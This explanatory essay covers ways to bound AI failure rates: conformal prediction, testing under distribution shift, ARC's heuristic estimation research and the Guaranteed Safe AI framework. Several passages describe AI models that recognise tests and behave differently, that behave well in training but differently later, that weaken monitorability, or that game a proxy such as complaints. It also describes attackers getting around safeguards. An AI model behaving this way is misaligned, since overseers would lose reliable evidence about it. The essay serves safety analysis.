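When a system makes mistakes too often for a bound on its failures to be very useful, conformal prediction can still quantify its uncertainty. This method, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability.

Take an image classifier that gives each possible label a probability, and suppose its users accept a 10% chance that the set will miss the correct label. The procedure has four steps:

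1. Collect 999 labelled images that the developers did not use to train the model. These are the calibration examples.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the model found the correct label surprising.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new image, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

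If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every label to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.15. A picture with probabilities of 0.60 for cat, 0.25 for fox and 0.10 for dog gets the set "cat or fox".

The proof requires only that the new image and the 999 calibration images be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 images is equally likely. The score of the new image's correct label is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. It is no higher than the threshold if its rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. Tied scores can only raise this probability.

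A poor model gets the same 90% coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger and less useful. The 90% is an average over possible calibration examples as well as new images. With one fixed set of 999 calibration examples, the long-run coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%.

The method also works for the two-unit network's output. If a tester runs the network on 999 uniformly random inputs and sorts the outputs, the 900th smallest will be about 0.68. The output on the next uniformly random input has a 90% chance of being no higher than that value. This bound is much tighter than the proved bound of 1, but about one output in ten will exceed it.

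Coverage of 90% overall can hide much worse results for some groups. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's patients have a rare condition. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 45% of these patients and 95% of the others, overall coverage is

0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 95% = 90%.

The hospital can calibrate separately for each group, but it has to name the groups in advance and collect enough examples from each. Statisticians have proved that no method can guarantee useful coverage for every individual input without stronger assumptions about the data.

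Conformal prediction needs a further adjustment for language models because nobody can list all their possible answers. In 2023, Victor Quach and colleagues had a model generate several answers to a question and used calibration examples to decide when to stop, so that the set of answers would probably contain an acceptable one. Also in 2023, Allen Ren and colleagues applied conformal prediction to robots that plan with a language model. If a user asks for "the bowl" when there are two bowls on the counter, the prediction set may contain two possible actions, and the robot asks which one the user meant.

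Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto used the idea in 2024 to remove false statements from long answers. Their method splits an answer into separate claims, scores the model's confidence in each, and deletes those below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold using calibration answers whose claims people have checked, so that, for example, at least 90% of the shortened answers contain no false claim. They reached targets of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original content. An answer can meet the guarantee without being useful, since deleting every claim would satisfy it, and the guarantee covers only prompts like those used for calibration.

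### When tests differ from use

All these guarantees hold only if the test inputs resemble the inputs in use. If the two-unit network passes 1,000 tests on uniformly random inputs, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below 0.3%. But it fails half the time if all its inputs come from the small corner described in the first section, because those inputs are then 10,000 times as likely as they were in the tests.

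Engineers can correct for a difference between test conditions and conditions of use if they understand the difference. Suppose a car's vision system fails on 0.1% of images in clear weather and 5% in snow. If 1% of the test images show snow, the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. For a place where 20% of images show snow, the engineers can reweight the same two rates to get 1.08%. More generally, if no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing. But someone has to justify the factor of ten. And if the tests had included no snow, the engineers could not have used them to estimate the failure rate in snow.

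Adversaries look for failures deliberately. Someone who wants the two-unit network to exceed 0.99 can enter x = 1 and y = 0, so the low failure rate on random inputs offers no protection. An attacker who can only guess can still succeed by trying repeatedly. By the same calculation that testers use, if each attempt to get around a model's safeguards has an independent 0.1% chance of success, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

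Unlike bridges and aircraft, AI models may detect signs that they are being tested and behave differently as a result. Good results may then show only how a model behaves when it detects those signs.

If a model might behave differently when it suspects a test, its test results are much weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests but writes in 900 of them that it suspects a test. Only the other 100 are direct evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate in that case rises from 0.3% to about 3%. Even 3% may be too low, since the model may have had suspicions that it did not write down.

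More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem, because the model could recognise those too. Developers can make tests more realistic or take samples from real use, which do not have to imitate anything but reveal a failure only after it has happened. Monitors can also stop a model before it causes harm, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls them a core approach. But *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute's pre-release tests indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

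### A proposal to certify AI models by sampling

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require developers of high-risk systems to manage risk, but do not specify an acceptable failure rate. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certificate. A public authority first chooses a maximum failure rate and describes the range of inputs the certificate must cover. The developer then uses the statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA to show that the system stays below that rate.

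RoMA starts with one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong answer. If these numbers follow a normal distribution, or do so after a transformation, RoMA uses the fitted curve to calculate how often a wrong answer would exceed a chosen confidence level. gRoMA repeats this for many inputs and averages the results. It then bounds the error in the average with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages of random values that lie within fixed limits.

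The division of work is sensible because how many failures society should accept is a political question. Publishing the threshold before testing also prevents a developer from choosing a convenient one after seeing the results. Outsiders can repeat the tests without access to the model's weights. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where an exact count was possible, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the true values and took less than 16 minutes.

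RoMA fits a normal distribution to its samples so that it can estimate the probability of failures that never occurred in them, but such a curve can match the middle of the data well and still be badly wrong about extreme values. The method can also miss a narrow region of failures, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. For language models with random typing errors in their input, the data often do not follow a normal distribution even after transformation. RoMA's estimate was still close in one exhaustive check, at 94.44% compared with a true value of 94.61%. But that gap of 0.17 percentage points is more than a million times the one-in-a-billion failure rate that Levy and Perl use in their main example.

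When the numbers are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest choosing a related range of inputs for which they are. This may make the calculation valid, but the certificate then covers inputs that suit the method instead of those the authority chose.

They describe how certification would work for their main example, a vision system for emergency braking, but report no test results. They write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance, but do not give the number. The inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples to estimate an average to within one in a billion with 99% confidence, which would take 73 years at a billion samples a second. The zero-failure bound requires only 4.6 billion tests for the same target because it applies when none of them fail, but that is still a very large number of realistic road scenes.

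The example also compares quantities with different units. The target is one failure in a billion hours, whereas the tools estimate the chance of failure for each altered image. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so the chance of failure for each image would have to be about 36,000 times lower than the hourly target, unless failures came in long bursts. And because the procedure starts only from images that the network classifies correctly, a pedestrian the network misses in the original photograph does not count as a failure.

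Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and inputs outside the chosen range, and they expect a separate monitor to detect when conditions leave that range. These limits matter less for a modest target in a stable setting. About 4,600 independent tests without a failure give 99% confidence that the failure rate is at most one in a thousand, without assuming a normal distribution. An authority could therefore keep the proposal's two stages and replace its statistical tools with this simpler bound.

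## Heuristic arguments as estimates without proof

Random testing gives little information about failures whose probability is much lower than one divided by the number of tests, and proving that such failures can't happen is usually infeasible for large networks. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposes heuristic arguments as another way to estimate quantities such as these failure rates. A heuristic argument works through a system's structure step by step, as a proof does, but fills any gap with a default guess. Its conclusion is a best estimate, which a later argument may overturn.

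The default guess is the presumption of independence. If nothing is known about how two quantities X and Y are related, the estimate of their average product is the product of their averages:

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y].

For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

Mathematicians have long reasoned this way about prime numbers. Roughly one in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime. Presuming that "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent gives an estimate of about N/(ln N)² pairs of primes that differ by 2 up to N, and infinitely many in total. The same reasoning gives the same estimate for x and x + 1, which is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. For x and x + 2, correcting for the known relationships between the two events raises the estimate by only about 30%.

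### The variance of the two-unit network

Suppose x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and call the outputs of the two units A = ReLU(x − y) and B = ReLU(y − x). A and B each average 1/6, so the network's output, A + B, averages 1/3. This requires no presumption about how A and B are related, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

The variance, which measures how widely the output spreads around its average, does depend on the relationship. Each unit has a variance of 1/18, and the variance of their sum is

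Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2(E[AB] − E[A]E[B]).

If the units are presumed independent, the expression in brackets is 0 and the estimate is 1/18 + 1/18 = 1/9. But x − y and y − x have opposite signs, so the units are never both positive and AB is always 0. Taking this into account changes the expression in brackets to 0 − 1/36 and lowers the estimate to 1/9 − 1/18 = 1/18, which is the true variance.

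The first estimate was higher than the true value, but it was not an upper bound. If a network instead subtracts the second unit from the first to output x − y, the presumption of independence again gives a variance of 1/9, but the true value is 1/6. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the relationship between the units, which is left out of the estimate.

Presuming that the units are independent doubles the estimated variance, but the error is much larger for rare outputs. If the units were independent, both could be fairly large at once, and their sum would exceed 0.99 about 4.3% of the time, more than 400 times the true figure of 0.01%. The presumption even gives a 1 in 24 chance that the output exceeds 1, which earlier sections proved impossible. The variance and probability estimates become exact once the argument includes the fact that the units are never positive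 together.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

Christiano and colleagues define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formally defined quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess at the quantity. A proof checker settles a claim only when it receives a valid proof or disproof. A heuristic estimator returns a number even without arguments, and it has to combine arguments when some raise the estimate and others lower it.

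The researchers list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- Its estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Its estimates add up as averages do, so the estimate for X + Y is the estimate for X plus the estimate for Y.
- It respects proofs. For example, given a proof that a quantity is never negative, it never returns a negative estimate, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments do not change its estimates.
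- Neither does repeating the arguments or changing their order.
- It presumes independence when no argument gives a reason to think that two quantities are related.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. One of their candidates, for logic circuits, could account for any correlation a user pointed out, but it often returned probabilities below 0 or above 1.

Heuristic estimators are deliberately not required to get closer to the truth with every valid argument. Take the sum of three unknown numbers, each either 1 or −1. The default estimate is 0. If someone proves that one of the numbers is 1, the estimate rises to 1. But if the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the correct proof made the estimate worse. Someone who wants to mislead can therefore select true arguments that all move the estimate in the same direction.

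### Proofs and estimates for the same model

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to pick out the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on their average-case accuracy, which is the share of all possible inputs that a model gets right. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 models.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* reports a trade-off between the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound on a model's accuracy. The longest proof runs the model on every input and gives its exact accuracy. If the input is four numbers with 64 possible values each, that takes about 16.8 million runs. The shortest proof establishes only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any model. Between these extremes, a proof can use knowledge of how the model works to avoid checking every case,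 and better understanding gives a tighter bound for the same length. But even the best bounds became looser as the proofs became shorter.

The bounds loosen because a proof has to allow for every way parts of the network affect each other, including small effects unrelated to the task. Suppose 100 such effects can each shift a score by up to 0.01 in either direction. A proof that doesn't establish how they combine must allow for a total shift of 1. If the effects are independent and each average zero, the total shift will typically be 0.1 or less.

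ARC's heuristic explanation of the same model roughly follows one of the proofs of intermediate length, but estimates these error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved bounds were. But a proved lower bound of 90% rules out an accuracy of 85%, while a heuristic estimate of 99% does not. ARC supported the work on compact proofs but thinks provable guarantees are unworkable for large networks, because they would require bounding so many small interactions.

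### Surprise accounting

A proof is finished when it reaches its conclusion, but a heuristic argument can always be missing something. ARC's surprise accounting measures how much an explanation leaves unexplained. The unit is the bit, which is the surprise of correctly predicting one toss of a fair coin. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

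The surprise of the explanation counts the facts about the system that the explanation relies on and that could easily have been different. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once those facts are known.

ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs "true" for all 256 possible input combinations. Without an explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coin tosses all coming up heads. The table shows how the total surprise falls as someone notices more of the circuit's structure.

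| What the explanation includes | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives "true" for three-quarters of random inputs | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves of the circuit follow a matching pattern | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
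| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The last of these facts completes the argument that one half of the circuit always gives the opposite answer to the other. The final OR gate therefore always has one true input, and the explanation amounts to a proof. The earlier explanations are not proofs, but they still make the behaviour less surprising.

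Surprise accounting can also help in deciding when to stop looking for a better explanation. If the total surprise is no more than the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour, there is no reason to expect one. The circuit's designer chose one half at random and built the other to be its opposite, so there is no further structure to find unless some arose by chance.

For a trained network, most of the selection happens during training. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* analyzes a ten-parameter network trained to find the position of the smaller of two numbers. The researchers used its weights to estimate an error rate of about one in 13,000 inputs, which is very close to the measured rate. Their explanation has a total surprise of about 40 bits. They think this plausibly matches the selection done by training, so they consider the network fully understood.

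### Competing with random sampling

Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has concentrated on a goal that is easier to test: estimating a network's average output more accurately than random sampling can with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how knowledge of structure could help. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is about one in 10¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to detect a probability this small, but estimating the three conditions separately takes about 3 million.

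The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants its methods to be "mechanistic", a term it has not defined formally. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, which an ARC researcher wrote in a personal capacity, describes a mechanistic method as one that never assumes that unexamined cases resemble the examined ones. The post's example is to estimate the average score of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, where a number scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40 divided by 1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate treats the unchecked scores as averaging 0, so it is 40 divided by 2³⁰, which is very close to 0.

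The mechanistic estimate is better here. The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude proved in November 2026, implies that the scores cancel almost as well as independent coin tosses would. If there had been a hidden pattern, the mechanistic estimate would have been wrong until someone pointed the pattern out, whereas a large enough sample would have shown its effect without explaining it.

ARC conjectures that mechanistic methods never have to lose to sampling. Its matching sampling principle says that every type of network has a mechanistic estimator which, given a suitable explanation of a particular network, is at least as accurate as sampling for the same computing time. The explanation can be no longer than the network's list of weights, up to a constant factor. If the sampler runs the network 1/ε² times, the estimator's squared error must on average be no more than

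ε² × the variance of the network's output.

The two-unit network's output has a variance of 1/18. With 1,000 runs, the sampler's average squared error is 1/18,000, so its estimate of the average output is typically off by about 0.007. The formula gives the average as exactly 1/3 in a few operations.

The explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes this loophole by requiring one explanation to serve for a whole family of questions about the network, with the error averaged over randomly chosen questions. The principle requires only that a good explanation exist, so ARC also has a more practical version in which a program must find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network.

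### Results for random networks

In 2025, ARC found mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true. In 2026, it published results for neural networks with random weights, which is how networks usually start training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate the average output of such a network for normally distributed inputs without running the network.

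The method describes the values in each layer by their cumulants, which are averages, variances, covariances and higher-order quantities that measure how far the values depart from a normal distribution. It starts with the cumulants of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate approximate cumulants for each layer in turn. The correction from 1/9 to 1/18 for the two-unit network came from including one such covariance.

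Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, their best method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of units in each layer). The proof covers polynomial activation functions. ReLU is not a polynomial, so they also tested the method on ReLU networks 256 units wide. With two hidden layers it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four it was 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, it was less efficient than sampling when it included fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the programs often take longer than sampling in practice, because nobody has seriously optimized them for real hardware.

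The theorem guarantees a limit only on the average squared error over randomly drawn weights. The estimate for any one network could still be far off, and the theorem does not apply to weights that someone has chosen or trained.

### Estimating low probabilities

ARC is especially interested in events too rare to appear in tests. In earlier experiments, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton estimated how often small language models would produce specific, very unlikely tokens. One method was to search for inputs that make the token more likely, then correct for having favoured them. Another was to fit a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolate to the rare cases. The input search did better, but according to *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, methods using the model's internals still beat plain sampling.

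Wu and colleagues tested their newer method on random networks with four hidden layers, the last of which recorded only whether each value passed a high threshold. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. With that many runs, plain sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for any event rarer than about one in 5,700. For events with a probability of about one in 570,000, the new method's typical error was under 30% of the true probability. It beat every alternative they tried until the probability fell to about one in 57 million.

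### Deeper networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods break down as networks get deeper. It set up a contest to improve them, in which programs receive the weights of random networks and must estimate the networks' average outputs within a fixed computing budget. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected that the best possible methods would not use sampling.

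Results from the first phase, which used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, did not support this. In *predicting a network without running*, the contestant jamesrahenry reports that the best documented entries relied on sampling. Several of them ran the network on inputs spread as evenly as possible instead of random ones. One team replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the exact value and found that this version would still have placed only about fifth.

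The size of the networks explains much of this. In jamesrahenry's tests, the formulas beat sampling up to a depth of about 24 layers in networks 64 units wide, and to more than 48 layers in networks 1,024 units wide. The first-phase networks were almost exactly the size at which the two approaches perform equally well. The second phase, which closed in October 2026, used networks 1,024 units wide and only 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Those dimensions should suit the formulas much better.

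### Errors with no known limit

The most serious objection to heuristic estimates is that nobody can say how wrong they might be. Christiano and colleagues give an example from Fermat's Last Theorem. If we presume that cubes and sums of two cubes are spread independently among the whole numbers, the equation a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution with probability 1, but in fact it has none. The presumption fails because any solution would generate others, and every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. The estimate accounted for chance but not for the possibility that a relationship like this had been overlooked.

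A statistical bound can also be wrong, but only with a stated probability if its assumptions hold. ARC has no comparable probability of error for heuristic estimates. It hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, using surprise accounting to detect when something remains unexplained. Christiano and colleagues point out that the presumption of independence has a good record in mathematics, where a large revision to a well-studied estimate would be a major discovery.

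That record may not carry over to neural networks. Unlike the prime numbers, which nobody designed, a network's units are trained to work together, so we should expect relationships between them. ARC accepts that its present methods would need to change for this reason. Particular high-order relationships can matter a great deal, and the estimator would need input specifying which ones to track. Sampling can check the resulting estimates for common events, but not for the very rare events that make heuristic estimates attractive.

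### Whether anyone can find the explanations

Even if every network has a good explanation, finding it may be too hard. *AlgZoo* includes a network that finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It has 432 parameters, while leading language models have billions of times as many. The researchers worked out what several of its units do but could not use this to produce an accuracy estimate competitive with sampling. They say doing so would be a major breakthrough.

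There is also a theoretical obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing the finished network would be hopeless. To get around this, ARC proposes watching training and recording each piece of structure as it forms. This would not help someone who receives a network from an untrusted developer without a record of its training.

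In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, who has come back to run the organization, thinks it very likely that all computational behaviour has a good explanation. He gives "less than 50-50" odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behaviour. The argument for optimism is that mathematicians have usually managed to explain the patterns they discovered by hand, so automated search might explain the patterns that automated training produces. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

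### From an estimate to a safer model

ARC plans to estimate the probability that a model causes a catastrophe, then train the model to reduce that estimate. A rare catastrophe may never occur during ordinary training, in which case the model would not learn to avoid it. An estimate based on the model's weights could include the catastrophe even if it had never happened. ARC hopes such an estimate would also expose a model that behaves well throughout training but would act differently later. In a small trial, Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

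Much of the plan is still missing, including a formal definition of a catastrophe. The *Mike's-Eye View* post calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's research. ARC would also like to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, but the post has no explanation of how this would work and doubts that anyone at ARC has one.

The plan also needs a description of the inputs that people will give the model. Analyzing the weights cannot show how often users ask for homework help, so ARC would learn this from samples. The post argues that sampling is safe here because training may have shaped the model to fool its examiners, whereas nothing has shaped the world to do so. This argument is reasonable for ordinary users but weaker for attackers, who choose inputs to cause failures.

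Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, and considers this a good return compared with other safety projects. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

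## Guarantees relative to a model of the world

The proof that the two-unit network's output never exceeds 1 does not show whether an output of 1 is safe. If the output controls how far a valve opens, the danger depends on the pressure in the pipe and on who is standing nearby. Safety depends on the system's effects in the world, so proving it requires a world model, a mathematical description of the environment in which the system acts. The resulting guarantee is that the system meets its specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

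### Probabilistic model checking

Ordinary model checking determines whether a system can reach a bad state. Few physical systems would pass, because almost any part can break. Probabilistic model checking instead calculates how likely the system is to reach one, using a model that gives the probability of every possible step.

Consider a machine with three possible states:

- A working machine degrades in the next hour with probability 0.001, and otherwise keeps working.
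- A degraded machine recovers in the next hour with probability 0.99, or causes a hazard with probability 0.01.
- A machine that has caused a hazard stays in that state.

Suppose the specification allows at most a 1% chance of a hazard in 1,000 hours. The model checker starts with a working machine and updates the probability of each state once for every hour:

new working = 0.999 × working + 0.99 × degraded

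new degraded = 0.001 × working

new hazard = hazard + 0.01 × degraded

After 1,000 updates the probability of a hazard is 0.993%, so the machine meets the specification. This figure has no sampling error, because the calculation includes every possible history of the machine instead of a random sample of them.

A certificate can establish the 1% limit with less work. Its scoring rule assigns 0 to the working state, 0.01 to the degraded state and 1 to the hazard state. In an hour, a working machine's score rises by an average of 0.001 × 0.01, or 0.00001, and a degraded machine's score stays the same on average. The average score after 1,000 hours is therefore at most 0.01. Since a hazard scores 1 and no score is negative, the probability of a hazard cannot exceed the average score. When a model has too many states to list, people or AI systems can search for a suitable scoring rule, and a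 checker only has to confirm how the average score changes in one step.

The calculation is exact, but the 0.001 it uses has to be estimated. If the true figure is 0.002, the chance of a hazard is 1.97% and the machine fails its specification. An engineer who saw five degradations in 5,000 hours would estimate 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.0003 to 0.0023. Over that interval, the chance of a hazard ranges from 0.3% to 2.3%.

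The structure of the model can also be wrong. This model assumes that a repaired machine is as good as new. If the first degradation causes lasting wear that makes later ones ten times as likely, the chance of a hazard is about 4%, higher than the original model gives for any value in the engineer's interval.

The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes a project that uses PRISM, a set of tools for probabilistic verification, to evaluate AI systems that automate business processes.

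### The Guaranteed Safe AI framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes this kind of guarantee for advanced AI. In its framework, a world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification within the world model. The evidence may be a proof, a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that becomes more accurate with more computation.

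The framework allows the AI to remain a black box. The AI might propose a plan or a small control program, which takes effect only if the verifier approves it. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, objects that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for formal verification tools. The framework avoids this objection because the verifier has to analyse only the proposal, but the AI has to produce proposals simple enough to verify.

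For a self-driving car, the world model would include the car's other parts, the weather, and the possible behaviour of other road users. The specification could be a set of traffic and safety rules, ranked by which the car should break first if it cannot follow them all. Monitors would check whether the model's assumptions still held on the road, and a simpler backup system would take over if they did not.

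Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by quality, from simulators that nobody can interpret, through causal models that experts have audited, to models proven consistent with the laws of physics. They rank specifications that hold in every possible world, and so need no model, above all of these. The bound of 1 on the two-unit network is a claim of this kind, which is also why we can learn so little about safety from it.

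### The argument that testing is not enough

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that advanced AI needs such a framework because tests alone cannot show that it is safe. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and its developers should have to show that it does.
2. To show this, developers need a quantitative limit on the risk of serious harm.
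3. Tests provide such a limit only if the inputs in use resemble the test inputs.
4. Advanced AI will often break this condition. Attackers look for unusual inputs, a model may recognise tests and behave differently in them, and the world changes as people adapt to AI.
5. Tests alone therefore cannot provide the limit.
6. A limit that still holds in new conditions has to come from an argument about how the AI's outputs affect the world, and this requires a world model.

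The case against relying on tests is strong. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, and users got around its safety measures within a day. Tests of self-driving cars can also become outdated. If human drivers learn that the cars always give way, they may drive more aggressively around them than they did during the tests.

The step to a world model is less secure. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the alternative of extracting an understandable set of rules from the AI and proving facts about those rules directly. A world model can also become outdated for the same reasons as a test. Its advantage is that engineers can write down the conditions it covers and check them during use. The argument also doesn't show that anyone can build a good enough model. If nobody can, the demand for strict standards implies that developers should not deploy the system.

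### Whether the world can be modelled well enough

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough for proofs to cover it. Engineers used formal verification to rule out internal bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. But they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

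Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Dickson argues that predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. Google researchers' map of a millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes.

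Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model only moves the problem. Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and might do better to study the possible threats directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a real benefit, since a critic can see the figure of 0.001 in the machine example and ask where it came from. But an explicit assumption may still be false. Their paper gives a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the system meets its specification in the model for n steps, then it does so in reality with probability at least

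(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a model of the world has an error rate of one in 1,000 per step, the chance that it matches reality for 1,000 steps in a row is only 37%. Raising that chance to 99% requires an error rate of about one in 100,000. To show that rate with 95% confidence, engineers would need to compare the model with reality for about 300,000 steps and find no error. At one step an hour, this would take 34 years with one machine.

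A proof about a world model is therefore still subject to the limits of testing, but people have to test the model rather than each new AI system. Once the model is well tested, they can use it to verify many systems. This saves less work if a new system does things that earlier tests of the model did not cover.

**Using several models.** Dalrymple and colleagues suggest replacing a single model with a probability distribution over many. Suppose an engineer is 90% confident in the simple model of the machine and assigns the other 10% to the model with lasting wear. The combined chance of a hazard is about 1.3%, so the machine no longer meets its 1% limit. This calculation accounts for the wear that the simple model ignores, but it depends on the engineer's 90% estimate and leaves out any model that nobody has thought of.

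**Conservative over-approximation.** A model can also include every behaviour the real system might have, along with some it could never have, so a proof that covers every behaviour in the model also covers the real system. Such a model needs bounds instead of complete data. The car in the section on automatic verification stops within 50 metres on any road that allows a deceleration of at least 4 metres per second squared, so nobody has to measure every road. The guarantee does not apply on ice, where the deceleration might be 1 metre per second squared and the stopping distance 200 metres.

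Dalrymple and colleagues propose treating people the same way, by allowing for everything they might do instead of predicting their actions. The table applies this to an operator who may delay repairing the degraded machine. Each hour in the degraded state carries a 1% chance of a hazard.

| What the model allows | Highest chance of a hazard in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Degradation probability of 0.001, recovery within an hour | 0.99% |
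| Degradation probability anywhere from 0.0003 to 0.0023, recovery within an hour | 2.3% |
| Degradation probability of 0.001, operator may wait up to ten hours | About 9% |
| Degradation probability of 0.001, operator may wait indefinitely | 59% |

All four limits are correct for their models. The last one needs almost no assumptions about the operator, but it is useless to anyone who requires a 1% limit. Over-approximation can answer Dickson only if a model broad enough to include the truth still gives a useful limit. Such a model often does for a car's brakes, but one that allowed for every human reaction to a chatbot with millions of users would rule out almost nothing.

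A runtime monitor can compare the world with the model while the system runs. If the machine degrades three times in its first 200 hours, which has about a one-in-900 chance under the simple model, the monitor can shut it down. But the first degradation might cause a hazard before the monitor has detected anything unusual.

Some systems are unsafe to shut down, so they need a backup that can bring them to a safe state. A car's backup could be hard braking. At 20 metres per second, a car that makes ten decisions a second travels 2 metres between them. If it needs at most 50 metres to stop, the verifier only has to check that the next 52 metres of road are clear of stationary obstacles, rather than predict the rest of the journey. The guarantee still depends on the brakes working and the sensors detecting obstacles.

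Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest verifying an AI's behaviour for a short period and then checking again. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives 99% for ten steps. But after 100 such periods the figure is back to 37%, unless the checks detect and correct errors in the model.

Their most ambitious reply is that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate world models must be possible. But people may be unable to inspect the AI's predictions. Causing harm may also take less knowledge than ruling it out, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a proof has to cover every possible plan.

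Dickson expected AI to help with theorem proving, but thought that only superintelligent AI, if any, would help much with the serious threats. AI systems have since made proofs about software much less work to produce, but a model of how a new virus affects people still needs real-world evidence, which is slow to collect.

### Whether anyone can specify harm

Even a perfect world model would not determine which outcomes count as harmful. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, so a specification that forbids false images would not prevent misinformation. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that "harm" is vague and that people disagree about borderline cases. They also warn that an easier-to-measure substitute may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it. For example, an AI that has to avoid complaints might make it harder to complain.

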